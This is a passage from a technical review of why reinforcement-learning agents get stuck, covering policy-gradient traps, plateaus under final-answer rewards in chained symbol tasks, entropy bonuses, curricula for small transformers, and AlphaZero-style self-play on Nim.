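The fourth step gives the excursion a higher return than staying. But a learner near θ = 0 chooses each move independently, so it hardly ever goes right several times in a row. Over ten steps with θ = 0.01, it goes right exactly once in 9.1% of episodes and at least twice in 0.43%. With θ = 0.001, these figures fall to 0.99% and 0.0045%. When θ shrinks tenfold, episodes with one move right become about ten times rarer, and those with two or more about a hundred times rarer.

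The derivative at θ = 0 is the limit of the change in cost divided by the change in θ, as the change in θ approaches zero. Terms in θ² or higher powers therefore contribute nothing to it. In the cost formula, the reduction in cost from going right twice in a row is in the term −12θ², which has zero slope at θ = 0. More data would only give the learner a more precise estimate of the same misleading slope.

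### Where the likeness to sign epistasis ends

Going right raises the cost when the agent is on the left and lowers it when the agent is on the right. This resembles sign epistasis, in which a change helps or harms depending on what else has changed. But a learner can't alter the moves in an episode one at a time, because θ controls all of them. Only a learner that takes small steps gets stuck. A search that compared whole policies would accept θ = 1 if it happened to try it, because the cost would fall from 5.4 to 1.2.

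Actual sign epistasis appears if each state has its own parameter:

| Action in the left state | Action in the right state | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| left | left | 5.4 |
| right | left | 10.0 |
| left | right | 3.0 |
| right | right | 1.2 |

Changing the left state's action nearly doubles the cost unless the right state's action has already changed, in which case it lowers the cost. The learner can therefore reach the best policy by changing the right state's action first. The gradient favors that change, since the right state contributed −0.48 to the slope. Once the agent stays on the right with a probability above 75%, going right from the left state also lowers the cost. With a shared parameter, the learner can't change the right state's action without also changing the left state's.

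Bhandari and Russo prove that, under general conditions, the gradient vanishes only at the best policies. Their conditions involve policy improvement, a classical method that picks the best action in each state, assuming that the agent follows its current policy afterwards. The guarantee holds if the class of policies contains the result of every such improvement, finding the improvement involves no local optima of its own, and the starting states cover every state that the best policy visits. The two-state problem shows that it isn't enough for the class to contain the best policy. For an agent that always goes left, the improved policy is to stay put in either state, which a single shared parameter can't express.

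Some restricted classes meet the condition, such as linear controllers for linear systems with quadratic costs. Others do not, but when a policy treats groups of states alike, *Approximation Benefits of Policy Gradient Methods with Aggregated States* (2020) shows that the loss at any point where the gradient vanishes is bounded by how much action values differ within a group. Merging similar states is therefore fairly safe, but the left and right states differ a lot. For an agent that otherwise always goes left, going right costs 6.8 from one and 4.8 from the other.

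Neural networks also share parameters between states, but that doesn't always create traps, as many of Rubin and Ringel's simplified models showed.

### Trying a policy for several steps

DeWeese and Qu propose a gradient that measures the effect of a change sustained for k steps instead of one. They treat a random policy as a probability distribution over deterministic policies, each of which always takes the same action in the same state. During training, the agent draws one of these policies, follows it for k steps, and then draws again. In the two-state problem, the agent goes right for k steps in a row with probability θ instead of θᵏ, so the effect of repeated moves appears in the first derivative.

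| k | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | very large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope at θ = 0 | +7.8 | +1.13 | −1.05 | −2.12 | −4.2 |

The learner escapes at k = 3, even though in episodes that start on the left, taking three steps to the right still has a slightly higher cost than staying. The reduction in cost in episodes that start on the right outweighs this increase. For very large k, the first draw determines almost the whole episode, and the cost becomes a straight line from 5.4 to 1.2.

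The method comes with a guarantee. Wherever this k-step gradient vanishes, or the learner stops at a local optimum on the edge of the allowed range, the average cost of a policy drawn from the lottery exceeds that of the best deterministic policy by at most

8γᵏg / (1 − γ),

where g is the largest cost of a single step. Gradient descent approaches this level with an additional error that shrinks in proportion to 1/T after T updates.

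The bound is conservative. In the two-state problem, it rules out getting stuck at θ = 0 only when k is at least 14. With γ = 0.99 and costs of at most 1 per step, it guarantees a gap below 1 only when k is at least 666.

The guarantee also holds only if the learner can adjust the probability of every deterministic policy separately. An agent that distinguishes 10 situations and has 4 actions has 4¹⁰, or about a million, such policies. Evaluating each for k steps takes longer as k grows, and for very large k the method amounts to testing every policy in full. The best deterministic policy can also be a weak standard for comparison. If an agent can't tell apart two rooms that require opposite moves, choosing at random may be better than any fixed choice.

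DeWeese and Qu tested the idea on five small problems, in which values of k between 3 and 7 were enough. In one, two agents each choose 0 or 1 and see only their own last choice. Matching zeros earn 3 per step and matching ones earn 10, but each agent loses 5 when it switches. Always choosing 0 is worth 24.2 and always choosing 1 is worth 95.8, yet with the ordinary gradient the agents stay at 0, because an agent that switches alone breaks the match. With the k-step gradient, they move away from 0 when k is at least 3. All five problems are small enough to calculate exactly, and DeWeese and Qu leave environments with unknown rules to future work.

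### With no restrictions, the starting states matter

Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, studied policies with separate parameters for every action in every state. They proved that following the exact policy gradient eventually leads to the best policy if every state has a positive probability of being the starting state and the steps are small enough. The objective may still have a complicated shape, but it has no local optimum that permanently traps the learner.

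The condition on the starting states is easy to violate. If the agent in the two-state problem always started on the left, a policy of always going left would never visit the right state. The slope of −0.48 that pointed towards the better policy would then be zero, and even separate parameters wouldn't help.

In one of DeWeese and Qu's problems, an agent starts in the middle of a row of seven cells. Its reward is 1 per step at the left end and 20 per step at the right end, but −3 in each of the two cells before the right end. Always going left is worth 7.29 and always going right is worth 140.67. The ordinary gradient never leaves the always-left policy, while the k-step gradient leaves it at k = 6. The average loss from trying the better policy for k steps grows from 1.34 at k = 1 to 4.18 at k = 5, then becomes a gain of 5.14 at k = 6, so someone who raised k gradually would see no sign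 that it was about to work.

Even when the gradient points the right way, it may be too small to follow. Agarwal and colleagues describe a long chain of states, with H intermediate states and a reward only at the far end, where one of four actions moves the agent forward. If the agent starts at the near end and chooses the forward action less than a quarter of the time in every state, the gradient is at most (1/3)^(H/4). At H = 600, that is less than 10⁻⁷¹, although the policy's value is about 75 below the best possible. A computer can represent a number this small, but rounding erases an update of that size when it is added to a probability of ordinary size. An agent learning from episodes would almost never see the reward.

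A favorable spread of starting states doesn't guarantee speed either. Most programs give each action a score and convert the scores into probabilities with a function called softmax. The slope for one score is then

discounted visits to the state × probability of the action × advantage of the action.

An action whose probability has fallen close to zero therefore recovers very slowly, even if it has become the best one. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, built a chain of states in which these delays compound. The learner is equally likely to start in any state, at first chooses at random among at most three actions, and knows the exact gradient. If one main state of the chain takes t updates to learn, the main state two places later takes at least about t¹·⁵. Ignoring constants, if the first state takes 1,000 updates,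 the third takes at least 32,000, the fifth 5.6 million and the seventh 13 billion.

The natural policy gradient avoids this delay by rescaling each update, so that the policy no longer changes more slowly for rare actions and rarely visited states. Agarwal and colleagues proved that it gets within ε of the best value in at most 2/((1 − γ)²ε) updates, however many states there are. With γ = 0.8, rewards between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.1, the limit is 500 updates. PPO builds on the same idea, but like any real learner it has to estimate the advantages, which the proof assumes are exact. Rescaling doesn't help when a single parameter controls both states, because it changes the size of the slope but not its sign.

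Agarwal and colleagues also proved that a stronger variant of the entropy bonus prevents extreme delays. This variant adds a penalty that grows without limit as an action's probability approaches zero, whereas the ordinary entropy bonus is bounded. They left open whether the ordinary bonus gives a similar guarantee.

### What plotted reward surfaces show

The cost in the two-state problem is a curve over a single parameter, but a neural network has thousands or millions of weights. In *Cliff Diving*, Sullivan, Terry and colleagues (2022) plotted slices of the reward landscape for 27 standard tasks. They trained a network with PPO, changed its weights by varying amounts in two random directions, and measured the average reward at each point of the grid.

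The reward surfaces for easy control tasks had broad, smooth peaks, while those for Atari games with rare rewards were mostly flat or full of spikes. Pitfall! was flat with several deep pits, and Private Eye had a large area of zero reward with a much higher peak far away. In Montezuma's Revenge, the plot showed higher peaks near the trained policy, which PPO had not found. But the typical measurement error for that game was 65% of the average reward, so some of these peaks may be noise.

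A slice can't show that a trained network is at a local optimum, because a point that looks like a peak in two random directions may slope upward in one of the many others. *Investigating the Impact of Action Representations in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2023) also found that such plots don't always explain how well an agent learns.

Sullivan and colleagues then followed the gradient itself and, in almost every task, found points in training where the reward stayed level or rose for a short distance and then dropped sharply. They restarted training from 12 of these "cliffs" and from 12 ordinary points. With one typical setting, a few updates of A2C lowered the reward by 4% at the cliffs and raised it by 2.3% at the ordinary points. PPO changed the reward by less than 0.1% at both kinds of point.

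The paper takes this as evidence that PPO works well because it avoids cliffs. But PPO never changed the average reward by more than 0.4% with any setting, even where there was no cliff, so a simpler possible explanation is that its steps were too small to take it over a cliff.

Other landscapes are rough at an even smaller scale. *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise* (2023) examined networks trained to imitate an expert and found that tiny changes to the weights could shift the reward by more than half of its maximum, even though the imitation error that training minimized changed almost linearly. Small errors in single actions can add up over an episode.

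According to *Mollification Effects of Policy Gradient Methods* (2024), the landscape is always smooth when the number of states is finite, but can be fractal when the environment is chaotic. Randomness in the policy smooths out the roughness because the gradient then averages over many slightly different actions. This randomness doesn't remove a broad hump like the one in the two-state problem, where the landscape is already smooth.

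## Multiplying a chain of symbols: plateaus and traps when only the final answer is rewarded

A language model that works through a calculation writes many intermediate steps, but its training often rewards only the final answer. Rubin and Ringel study a version of this problem that is small enough to compute exactly.

### The task

The learner reads a string of T symbols and combines them from left to right. After each symbol it writes one token, which can serve as a note for the next step. It earns a reward of 1 if the last token is the correct result and 0 otherwise, whatever it wrote before. This is an example of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the answers.

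The task comes in three versions:

- In parity, the symbols are 0 and 1, and the running result is 1 if the number of ones so far is odd.
- In addition modulo 5, the learner adds the symbols and keeps the remainder after dividing by 5. The string 3, 4, 1 has the running results 3, 2, 3.
- In scrambled multiplication, a 5 × 5 table gives the result for each pair of symbols. Every symbol appears once in each row and column, as in a sudoku. (Mathematicians call this a quasigroup.)

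The policies are tables too. In the simplest kind, each entry sets the token to write for one combination of step number, current symbol and previous token. These policies don't receive earlier symbols, so the previous token is their only memory of them. For parity with ten symbols, the table has 38 entries, two for the first step and four for each later one. Other versions also take a few neighboring symbols as input.

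### One lost distinction

A correct parity policy writes 1 whenever exactly one of the current symbol and the previous token is 1. A simpler policy copies the current symbol at every step. Here are both on two strings that differ only in their first symbol:

| String | Tokens of the correct policy | Tokens of the copying policy | Is the copied answer right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 01011 | 01101 | 01011 | yes |
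| 11011 | 10010 | 11011 | no |

After two symbols, the copying policy has written a 1 for both strings, although one running parity is odd and the other even. From then on it receives the same token and the same symbols in both cases, so it must give the same final answer, which is wrong for one of the strings. This happens with every such pair of strings, so the copying policy scores 50%, no better than guessing.

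A step can also lose the running result for only one of the two symbols. Suppose one step works properly when it reads a 0 but always writes 0 when it reads a 1. The policy is then right on all strings with a 0 in that position and on half of the others, which gives 75%. Rubin and Ringel derive a formula that covers every case:

reward = ½ + ½ × μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T.

The factor μ is 1 for a step that works, −1 for a step that swaps odd and even, ½ or −½ for a step that loses the result for one symbol, and 0 for a step that loses it altogether. Two swaps cancel out. From this they counted how many tables earn each reward. For ten symbols, the numbers are:

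| Reward | Number of tables |
|---|---|
| 100% | 512 |
| 75% | 18,432 |
| 62.5% | 294,912 |
| between 50% and 62.5% | about 1 billion |
| exactly 50% | about 273 billion |
| below 50% | 1 billion |

There are 512 perfect tables because each of the nine intermediate tokens can have either meaning, as long as the next step uses the same meaning. More than 99% of all tables score exactly 50%, so the problem looks almost as hard as Needle, the bit-string problem that rewards only one string.

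### A path that never loses reward

The plateau at 50% does have exits. Take the copying policy on strings of three symbols. None of the ten possible single changes to its table affects the reward, so the exact gradient is zero. But four changes in a row make it perfect:

| Change to the table | Reward |
|---|---|
| none (copying policy) | 50% |
| step 2, symbol 0 after token 1: write 1 instead of 0 | 50% |
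| step 2, symbol 1 after token 1: write 0 instead of 1 | 50% |
| step 3, symbol 0 after token 1: write 1 instead of 0 | 75% |
| step 3, symbol 1 after token 1: write 0 instead of 1 | 100% |

The first two changes make the second token record the running parity. They don't increase the reward, because the third step doesn't use that token yet, but they make the last two changes worthwhile.

Rubin and Ringel prove that such a path exists from every starting table in all versions of the task. The proof assumes that the symbols are independent, that each step has its own table entries, and that the policy sees only the current symbol and its previous token. It builds the path as follows:

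1. Find the first step at which two different running results share a token. Until then, each token stands for exactly one result.
2. Change the entries at that step so that the token depends only on the new running result, choosing for each result the token that leads to the highest reward. This can't lower the reward.
3. If two results still share a token, some other token must be unused, because there are as many tokens as results. The next step's entries for the unused token never come into play, so changing them costs nothing. Set them to the best continuation for one of the two results, then switch that result to the unused token.
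4. Move on to the next step with a shared token. When none is left, correct any wrong entries at the last step, each of which raises the reward.

Suppose that in addition modulo 5, the running sums 2 and 4 both produce the token 2, and no sum produces the token 4. The path first prepares the next step's entries for token 4 and then makes the sum 4 produce that token. A gradient can't make the first change, because the policy never visits those entries. The grid world with the pit had the same difficulty.

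The result also holds for policies that choose tokens at random. If such a policy is at a local optimum and an entry mixes two tokens, both must lead to the same reward, since otherwise shifting probability to the better one would raise the reward. All the probability can therefore move to one token without lowering the reward, and repeating this for every entry produces an ordinary table.

The theorem doesn't cover policies that see neighboring symbols. For these, Rubin and Ringel have only experiments, in which they also found no traps.

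### Why training stalls without a trap

The experiments compare two ways of changing the table. The search goes through the entries in random order, proposes a random token for each, and accepts it unless the reward falls. Training keeps a probability for every token and shifts a random 30% of the entries part of the way towards the tokens with the highest expected reward. Rubin and Ringel compute both exactly, so sampling noise plays no role. The table shows how many runs reached a perfect score:

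| Task | Extra symbols the policy sees | Search | Training | Training with resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| parity, length 10 | none | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| addition modulo 5, length 8 | none | 60 of 60 | 17 of 60 | 59 of 60 |
| scrambled, length 8 | none | 60 of 60 | 23 of 60 | 60 of 60 |
| scrambled, lengths 3–5 | two earlier, one later | 12 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| scrambled, lengths 3–6 | one earlier, one later | 12 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
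| scrambled, lengths 4–6 | two earlier, one later | 12 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| scrambled, length 7 | three later | 12 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

Excluding parity, the search succeeded in all 168 runs, while training succeeded in only 40. Rubin and Ringel attribute the difference to how each method treats ties. When two tokens earn the same reward, the search picks one and can later switch to the other, whereas training splits the probability evenly between them. A token written at random carries no information, so the next step gains nothing by responding to it. As long as the next step ignores the token, every choice of token earns the same reward, so neither step changes.

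Parity is probably easier to train on because a random starting table almost never makes two factors in the formula exactly zero. This leaves some slope, which an exact computation can follow however small it is.

Resets help the policy cross plateaus. Rubin and Ringel replaced 2% of the table entries with random ones every ten iterations, 100 times in all, and then let training continue undisturbed. The number of perfect runs outside parity rose from 40 to 155. In the last row of the table, resets raised the average reward from 76% to 94% but produced no perfect run. That task has the widest plateaus, and even the search was slow there. One run could easily have seemed trapped at 96% after 20,000 passes through the table, but it reached 100% by the 50,000th.

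### Testing a plateau for exits

A reward curve can't settle whether a run is trapped, but an exhaustive check can:

1. Starting from the final policy, list every policy that single changes can reach while the reward stays exactly the same.
2. For each policy on the list, try every single change and look for one that raises the reward.
3. If such a change exists, the plateau has an exit. If the list is complete and no change on it raises the reward, the policy is in a trap.

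Frank and colleagues mapped the flat regions of their logic puzzles in much the same way. Larger plateaus take more computation. One of Rubin and Ringel's tables has 4,525 entries with five possible tokens each, so there are 18,100 single changes to test for every policy on the list. Rubin and Ringel stopped each search at 100,000 policies and counted any that reached this limit as undecided. Nobody can run the test on a large language model, partly because it needs exact rewards. An estimate from a limited number of episodes can't distinguish an equal reward from a slightly lower one.

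### Traps from correlated symbols

The proof fails if the symbols aren't independent. Rubin and Ringel generated parity strings in which each symbol repeated the previous one with probability 0.9, and then examined every possible table for lengths up to 8:

| Length | Tables | Local optima | Traps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16,384 | 648 | 8 |
| 5 | 262,144 | 14,656 | 32 |
| 6 | 4.2 million | 141,280 | 160 |
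| 7 | 67 million | 3.6 million | 576 |
| 8 | 1.1 billion | 35 million | 2,432 |

For chains of length 8, a learner could leave more than 99.99% of the local optima without losing reward. Yet about one search in eight ended in a trap, because searches from many different starting points lead to the few traps that exist. The number of local optima is therefore a poor guide to how often a learner gets stuck.

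Every trap was a shortcut policy that discarded one or two of the input symbols and relied on the correlation to guess them. The eight traps at length 4 are simple enough to work out by hand. They discard the fourth symbol and in effect guess that it equals the third. Two equal symbols don't change the parity, so the policy computes the parity of the first two symbols and passes it on unchanged. It is right whenever the last two symbols agree, which is 90% of the time. (The eight traps differ only in what their intermediate tokens mean.) The shortest way out takes four changes:

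| Change to the table | Reward, correlated symbols | Reward, independent symbols |
|---|---|---|
| none (shortcut policy) | 90% | 50% |
| step 3, symbol 1 after token 1: write 0 instead of 1 | 86% | 50% |
| step 4, symbol 1 after token 1: write 0 instead of 1 | 86.5% | 62.5% |
| step 3, symbol 1 after token 0: write 1 instead of 0 | 91% | 75% |
| step 4, symbol 1 after token 0: write 1 instead of 0 | 100% | 100% |

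With independent symbols, the same four changes never lower the reward. With correlated symbols, the first change lowers the reward by four percentage points and every alternative lowers it by at least as much, so the policy does better by keeping the shortcut. In longer strings, a trapped policy may make two such guesses, each right 90% of the time. Its answer is then correct 82% of the time, because it is correct when both guesses are right or both are wrong (0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82).

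The shortcut is a heuristic because it earns 90% in training but drops to 50%, the level of guessing, when the symbols are independent. The correct policy earns more than the shortcut in training, so the problem isn't underspecification.

### Traps from shared table entries

A policy can also use the same table entries at every step. A shared table can still express the perfect policy, because the rule for combining symbols never changes, but the proof no longer holds, even when the symbols are independent. A token that is unused at one step may be in use at another, so the path has no unused entries to prepare without affecting the reward. Changing an entry to repair one step also changes what the policy does at all the others. In the two-state problem, a single shared parameter caused a similar conflict.

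Rubin and Ringel ran the search 12 times on scrambled multiplication with seven symbols and a shared table. No run reached a perfect score. They stopped at 12 different rewards between 83% and 97.6%, and running them four times as long changed nothing. The exhaustive check confirmed that ten of these stopping points were traps and left two undecided. In two of the traps, every single change lowered the reward.

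These barriers are common but tiny. Escaping a trap typically means failing on a few strings for a while, and each of the 78,125 possible strings accounts for only about 0.001% of the reward. When the symbols are correlated, traps are rarer but the barriers are much higher.

### The entropy bonus

An entropy bonus works against the ties and the unvisited entries by keeping the policy random. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its choices:

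H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …),

where p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities of the possible tokens. It is 0 if the policy always writes the same token, and ln 5, or about 1.61, if it chooses evenly among five. Training then maximizes

average reward + τ × entropy,

and the coefficient τ sets how much randomness is worth. Rubin and Ringel's table policies add up the entropies of all entries, whereas most programs count only the states that the policy visits, so coefficients from the two versions aren't comparable.

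*Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016) added an entropy bonus to keep policies from settling too early on a fixed, mediocre behavior. The bonus is usually said to work by encouraging exploration, but it also changes the shape of the objective. In *Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization* (2018), Ahmed, Le Roux and colleagues trained an agent on a five-by-five grid with a good reward in one corner and a worse one in another. They used exact gradients, so the agent didn't need to explore to learn the gradient, yet about 25% of the starting policies ended at the worse reward. With a bonus that shrank during training, none did. Around the worse policy, no direction they sampled improved the reward, but many improved the sum of reward and bonus.

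With a bonus, every token keeps some probability, so the policy at least occasionally visits every entry it can reach, and their gradient is no longer exactly zero. In the tables, the right coefficient raised the number of perfect runs from 0 to 32 out of 36 on the three tasks with mixed lengths, but helped little or not at all on the others. The useful range was narrow. The best coefficients were between 0.000018 and 0.000056, and the gain had disappeared by 0.0001.

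Too large a bonus fails because random tables vastly outnumber correct ones. Rubin and Ringel show this with a method from the physics of spin glasses, magnets whose atoms pull on each other in conflicting directions. They give every table a weight of exp(reward/τ), so τ acts like a temperature. For parity with ten symbols, the 512 perfect tables carry the same total weight as the 273 billion tables at 50% when τ is about 0.025. A small rise in τ past that value shifts almost all the weight from perfect tables to tables that do no better than guessing. The threshold falls roughly in proportion to 1/T, so longer strings allow less randomness.

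### Transformers and a curriculum

Rubin and Ringel then trained small transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, on the same tasks. Each transformer had about 790,000 parameters and started from random weights. They had already tried several training algorithms, exploration methods and curricula without a strong bonus, and all had failed at length 4.

The successful runs combined a strong bonus with a curriculum. Training began with strings of a single symbol, and the maximum length rose by one whenever average accuracy passed 90%. Shorter strings stayed in the mix. The final test used 2,000 new strings of length 8:

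| Entropy coefficient | Addition modulo 5 | Scrambled multiplication | Parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | all runs at chance | all runs at chance | all runs at chance |
| 0.3 | 5 of 8 runs above 95% | 3 of 8 runs above 95% | all runs at chance |
| 1 | all 5 runs succeeded, at about 99% | about 22%, near chance | 2 of 5 runs succeeded |

With a coefficient of 0.3, runs with the curriculum reached lengths of up to 18 in addition and 20 in scrambled multiplication. These networks learned a step-by-step procedure from final answers alone, which is relevant to the dispute over whether RLVR can create new abilities. But no single coefficient worked for all three tasks. Parity was the hardest for transformers, although the tables had solved it every time.

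The parity formula shows why a curriculum matters when a learner has to estimate rewards from episodes. Suppose every step chooses the right token 60% of the time, which makes each factor μ equal to 0.2. With ten symbols, perfecting one step raises the reward by ½ × 0.2⁹ × 0.8, or about 0.0000002. Detecting that increase would take trillions of episodes. With two symbols, the same improvement raises the reward by 0.08, which is detectable after a few hundred episodes. Once the first two steps work, their factors are 1, and a third step is about as easy to learn as the second.

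*When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (Barzilai, Wolf and Basri, 2026) proves a similar result for a learner that must learn which of d bits count towards the parity. If the learner starts by choosing at random, a correct choice about one bit raises its chance of success by only one part in 2^(d−1), or about one part in 500,000 for 20 bits.

Easy examples also help pretrained models. In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) study a task with two separate chains of n points. The model starts at one point, names further points one by one, and earns a reward if it reaches the end of the correct chain. They prove that a simple transformer learns to follow the chain in time proportional to n² if enough training examples start close to the end. If all examples start far from it, even exponentially long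 training leaves the model's behavior practically unchanged. A long sequence of steps almost always includes a wrong jump, after which the model is equally likely to reach either end, so getting slightly better at single steps barely affects the reward.

They also trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small language model, on systems of equations. Training only on the hardest problems, level 15, gave 52.9% accuracy at that level. An even mix of levels 1 to 15 gave 96.2%, and a mix of levels 1 to 10 gave 91.6%, even though none of its problems were as hard as the test problems. Training on very easy problems alone didn't work.

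### Does the landscape stay benign in a neural network?

A transformer shares its weights across steps, so it might get stuck in the same traps as the shared tables. To check, Rubin and Ringel trained a transformer to imitate a series of tables from successful searches, one after another. They then moved the weights in a straight line from each imitation to the next and measured the reward along the way. On 159 of the 180 lines, the reward never fell below the lower of its two endpoint values, and the largest drop below that value was 0.2 percentage points. The transformer can therefore follow nearly the same path as a table with separate entries. However, it was trained to imitate the tables along that path, so the experiment doesn't show that training on rewards would find it.

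Resets are harder to apply to a transformer, because it has no table entries to redraw. The closest substitute tried was shuffling the meanings of the tokens during some episodes. At length 2, the best version raised accuracy from about 42% to 54%, but none of the eight runs solved the task.

A coefficient of 0.3 is also 10 to 100 times larger than usual, and Rubin and Ringel expect it to damage pretrained models. Experiments with smaller coefficients support this. In *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a coefficient of 0.005 made the randomness of a seven-billion-parameter mathematics model rise sharply after 40 training steps, while 0.001 did not. *Revisiting Entropy Regularization* (2025) reports a sudden drop in accuracy and much longer answers at 0.1. These coefficients aren't strictly comparable with 0.3, since a language model chooses among tens of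 thousands of tokens and has many more ways to be random. But too small a bonus doesn't prevent entropy collapse, the loss of randomness that often occurs when language models train on rewards.

Pretraining can also leave a model with a poor answer that it can improve only by changing two tokens at once. In Barzilai and colleagues' example, a model reads a 1 or a 2, with equal chance, and then writes two tokens, each a 1 or a 2. Writing 1, 1 always earns the reward. Writing 2, 2 earns it only if the input was 1, and mixed answers never earn it. Unlike in Rubin and Ringel's tasks, the reward also depends on the intermediate token. This is reciprocal sign epistasis, because changing either token of 2, 2 alone lowers the chance of reward from 50% to 0, while changing both raises it to 100%.

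Let p be the probability that the model writes a 1 at each step, whatever the input. It succeeds with probability p if it writes a 1 first and (1 − p)/2 if it writes a 2 first. These probabilities are equal at p = 1/3. A model that starts at p = 30% therefore learns to write 2, 2 and stays at a reward of 50%, while one that starts at p = 40% learns the perfect answer.

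## Nim: winning more games without learning the winning rule

Rubin and Ringel's learners could write down a running result after each symbol, so they never had to combine more than two values at once. In Nim, by contrast, a player has to take every heap into account to choose a move, and the only reward comes at the end of the game. In *Impartial Games*, Zhou and Riis (2022) trained a program to play Nim against itself. On the larger boards, it got better for a time at beating its earlier versions, but it still assessed positions poorly.

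### The nim-sum

Nim starts with several heaps of counters. Two players take turns removing one or more counters from any one heap. Whoever takes the last counter wins.

Charles Bouton published a complete solution in 1901. Write the size of each heap in binary and add up each column without carrying, so that a column gives 1 if it contains an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise. The result is the nim-sum, and each of its digits is the parity of one column. For the board [1, 3, 5, 7, 9]:

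| Heap | Eights | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Nim-sum | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The nim-sum is 1001 in binary, or 9. With perfect play, the player to move loses if the nim-sum is 0 and wins otherwise. Every move changes exactly one heap, so any move from a nim-sum of 0 makes it nonzero. From any other nim-sum, at least one move leads back to 0. Here, taking the whole heap of nine removes a one from the eights column and a one from the ones column, which leaves 0. None of the other 24 legal moves wins. The first player can then restore 0 after each of the opponent's moves until the board is empty.

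A small change to the board can change the winning move. If the heap of seven had five counters instead, the nim-sum would be 11, and the only winning move would be to take seven counters from the heap of nine.

Nim is an impartial game, meaning both players always have the same moves available. By the Sprague–Grundy theorem, every position in a finite impartial game where the last player to move wins is equivalent to a single Nim heap. A program that can't learn the nim-sum may therefore struggle with many other games.

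### Training by self-play

AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength in chess, shogi and Go, started with only the rules and learned from games against itself. Its policy network gives each legal move a probability. Its value network estimates, on a scale from −1 to 1, how good a position is for the player to move. The program uses them as follows:

1. Before each move, a tree search simulates many lines of play. It favors moves that have a high probability from the policy network, lead to positions with good value estimates, or have had few simulations so far.
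2. The program plays the move with the most simulations, apart from some random variation in the opening.
3. After the game, the value network trains to predict the winner from each position, and the policy network trains to match how the search divided its simulations among the moves.

Better networks improve the search, which then gives the networks better examples. But if the networks are no better than guessing, the search gets no useful guidance and the examples don't improve.

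Zhou and Riis built a program of this kind for boards with five, six and seven heaps. The five-heap board was [1, 3, 5, 7, 9], the sixth heap had 11 counters, and the seventh had 13. The input was a list with a 1 for each counter still on the board, a 0 for each counter taken, and a −1 between heaps. The two networks shared an LSTM (long short-term memory), a network that reads a sequence item by item and updates a memory, here of 128 units, as it goes. In principle, an LSTM can use this memory to track a running parity.

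| | 5 heaps | 6 heaps | 7 heaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible positions | 3,840 | 46,080 | 645,120 |
| Simulations per move | 50 | 60 | 100 |
| Rating against earlier versions | rose quickly | rose slowly | rose, then levelled off after about 420 rounds of training |
| Policy network's favorite move | much better than random | advantage over random shrinks | almost the same as random |
| Positions the value network judged correctly | about 90% | just over 60% | about 50% |
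| Positions that are wins for the player to move | 90% | 92.5% | 94% |

The last row follows from the nim-sum, and it makes the value network's results look worse. On five heaps, 3,456 of the 3,840 positions are wins, so a network that called every position a win would also be right 90% of the time. On seven heaps, it would be far more accurate than the trained network. The trained network didn't learn to call every position a win because in each game, the winner's positions are labeled wins and the loser's losses, so about half the labels are wins whatever the true proportion. With these labels, a network that can't tell winning positions from losing ones outputs values near zero.

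The policy network's accuracy is better evidence, and it also fell towards chance as the boards grew. The program's rating could still rise because it was measured only against earlier versions, which had the same gaps. Zhou and Riis conclude that on seven heaps the networks memorized the results of common positions without learning a rule that would work in new ones.

### What the search can and can't repair

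On the starting position with five heaps, the policy network gave the winning move a probability of 97.9%. On [1, 3, 5, 5, 9], which differs by only two counters, it gave 97.4% to taking eight counters from the heap of nine, although the winning move is to take seven. The search tried the winning move about once in the first 65,536 simulations and about nine times in 4.2 million.

The value network correctly rated taking eight as a bad move. But it also gave poor values to the next three moves on the policy network's list, so it may have rated almost every position as a win for the opponent, including the one after the right move. If so, its values would not have led the search back to that move.

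Search corrects the policy network's error more easily when the network is less confident. On [1, 3, 3, 5, 4, 10], the network gave its highest probability, only 47.4%, to a losing move. After 65,536 simulations, the search had used more than half of them on the winning move. But on the starting position with seven heaps, the networks gave all 49 moves similar probabilities and values near zero. After four million simulations, two of the three winning moves had received 1.15% and 0.65% of them, less than the 2% each would get from an equal split.

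In chess, search usually makes up for such errors. Zhou and Riis set up a chess endgame that works like a small game of Nim and gave it to Leela Chess Zero, a strong open-source program of the same design. Its policy network assigned a probability of 50.4% to a losing pawn move, but the search found the right move after looking at only a few positions.

### Champions and experts

Zhou and Riis distinguish two levels of mastery. A champion gets the best possible result against any opponent from the normal starting position. An expert finds the best move in every position that legal play can reach.

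Suppose the board has one heap of two counters and 100 heaps of one, or [2, 1, …, 1]. The winning opening is to take both counters from the first heap. Every remaining heap then holds a single counter, so the players' later choices don't affect the result, and the first player wins. An agent that moves first can therefore win every game from this board by learning only the opening move.

An expert must also handle positions where the heap of two remains but some of the single counters are gone. The winning move is to take both counters from that heap if the number of remaining single counters is even, and one if it is odd. *Overcoming a Learning Bottleneck in Impartial Games* (Riis, 2024) uses this to prove that any agent that always finds the winning move on such boards must compute parity.

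This is a case of underspecification. The champion already wins every game it starts, so learning the parity rule would not increase its reward. A champion can also steer the game away from positions it would misplay, unless an opponent forces it into them, as attackers of Go programs have done. The seven-heap program, by contrast, could have earned more reward by playing better but didn't learn to, and it couldn't reliably find a winning move even in the starting position.

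### Why gradients carry so little information

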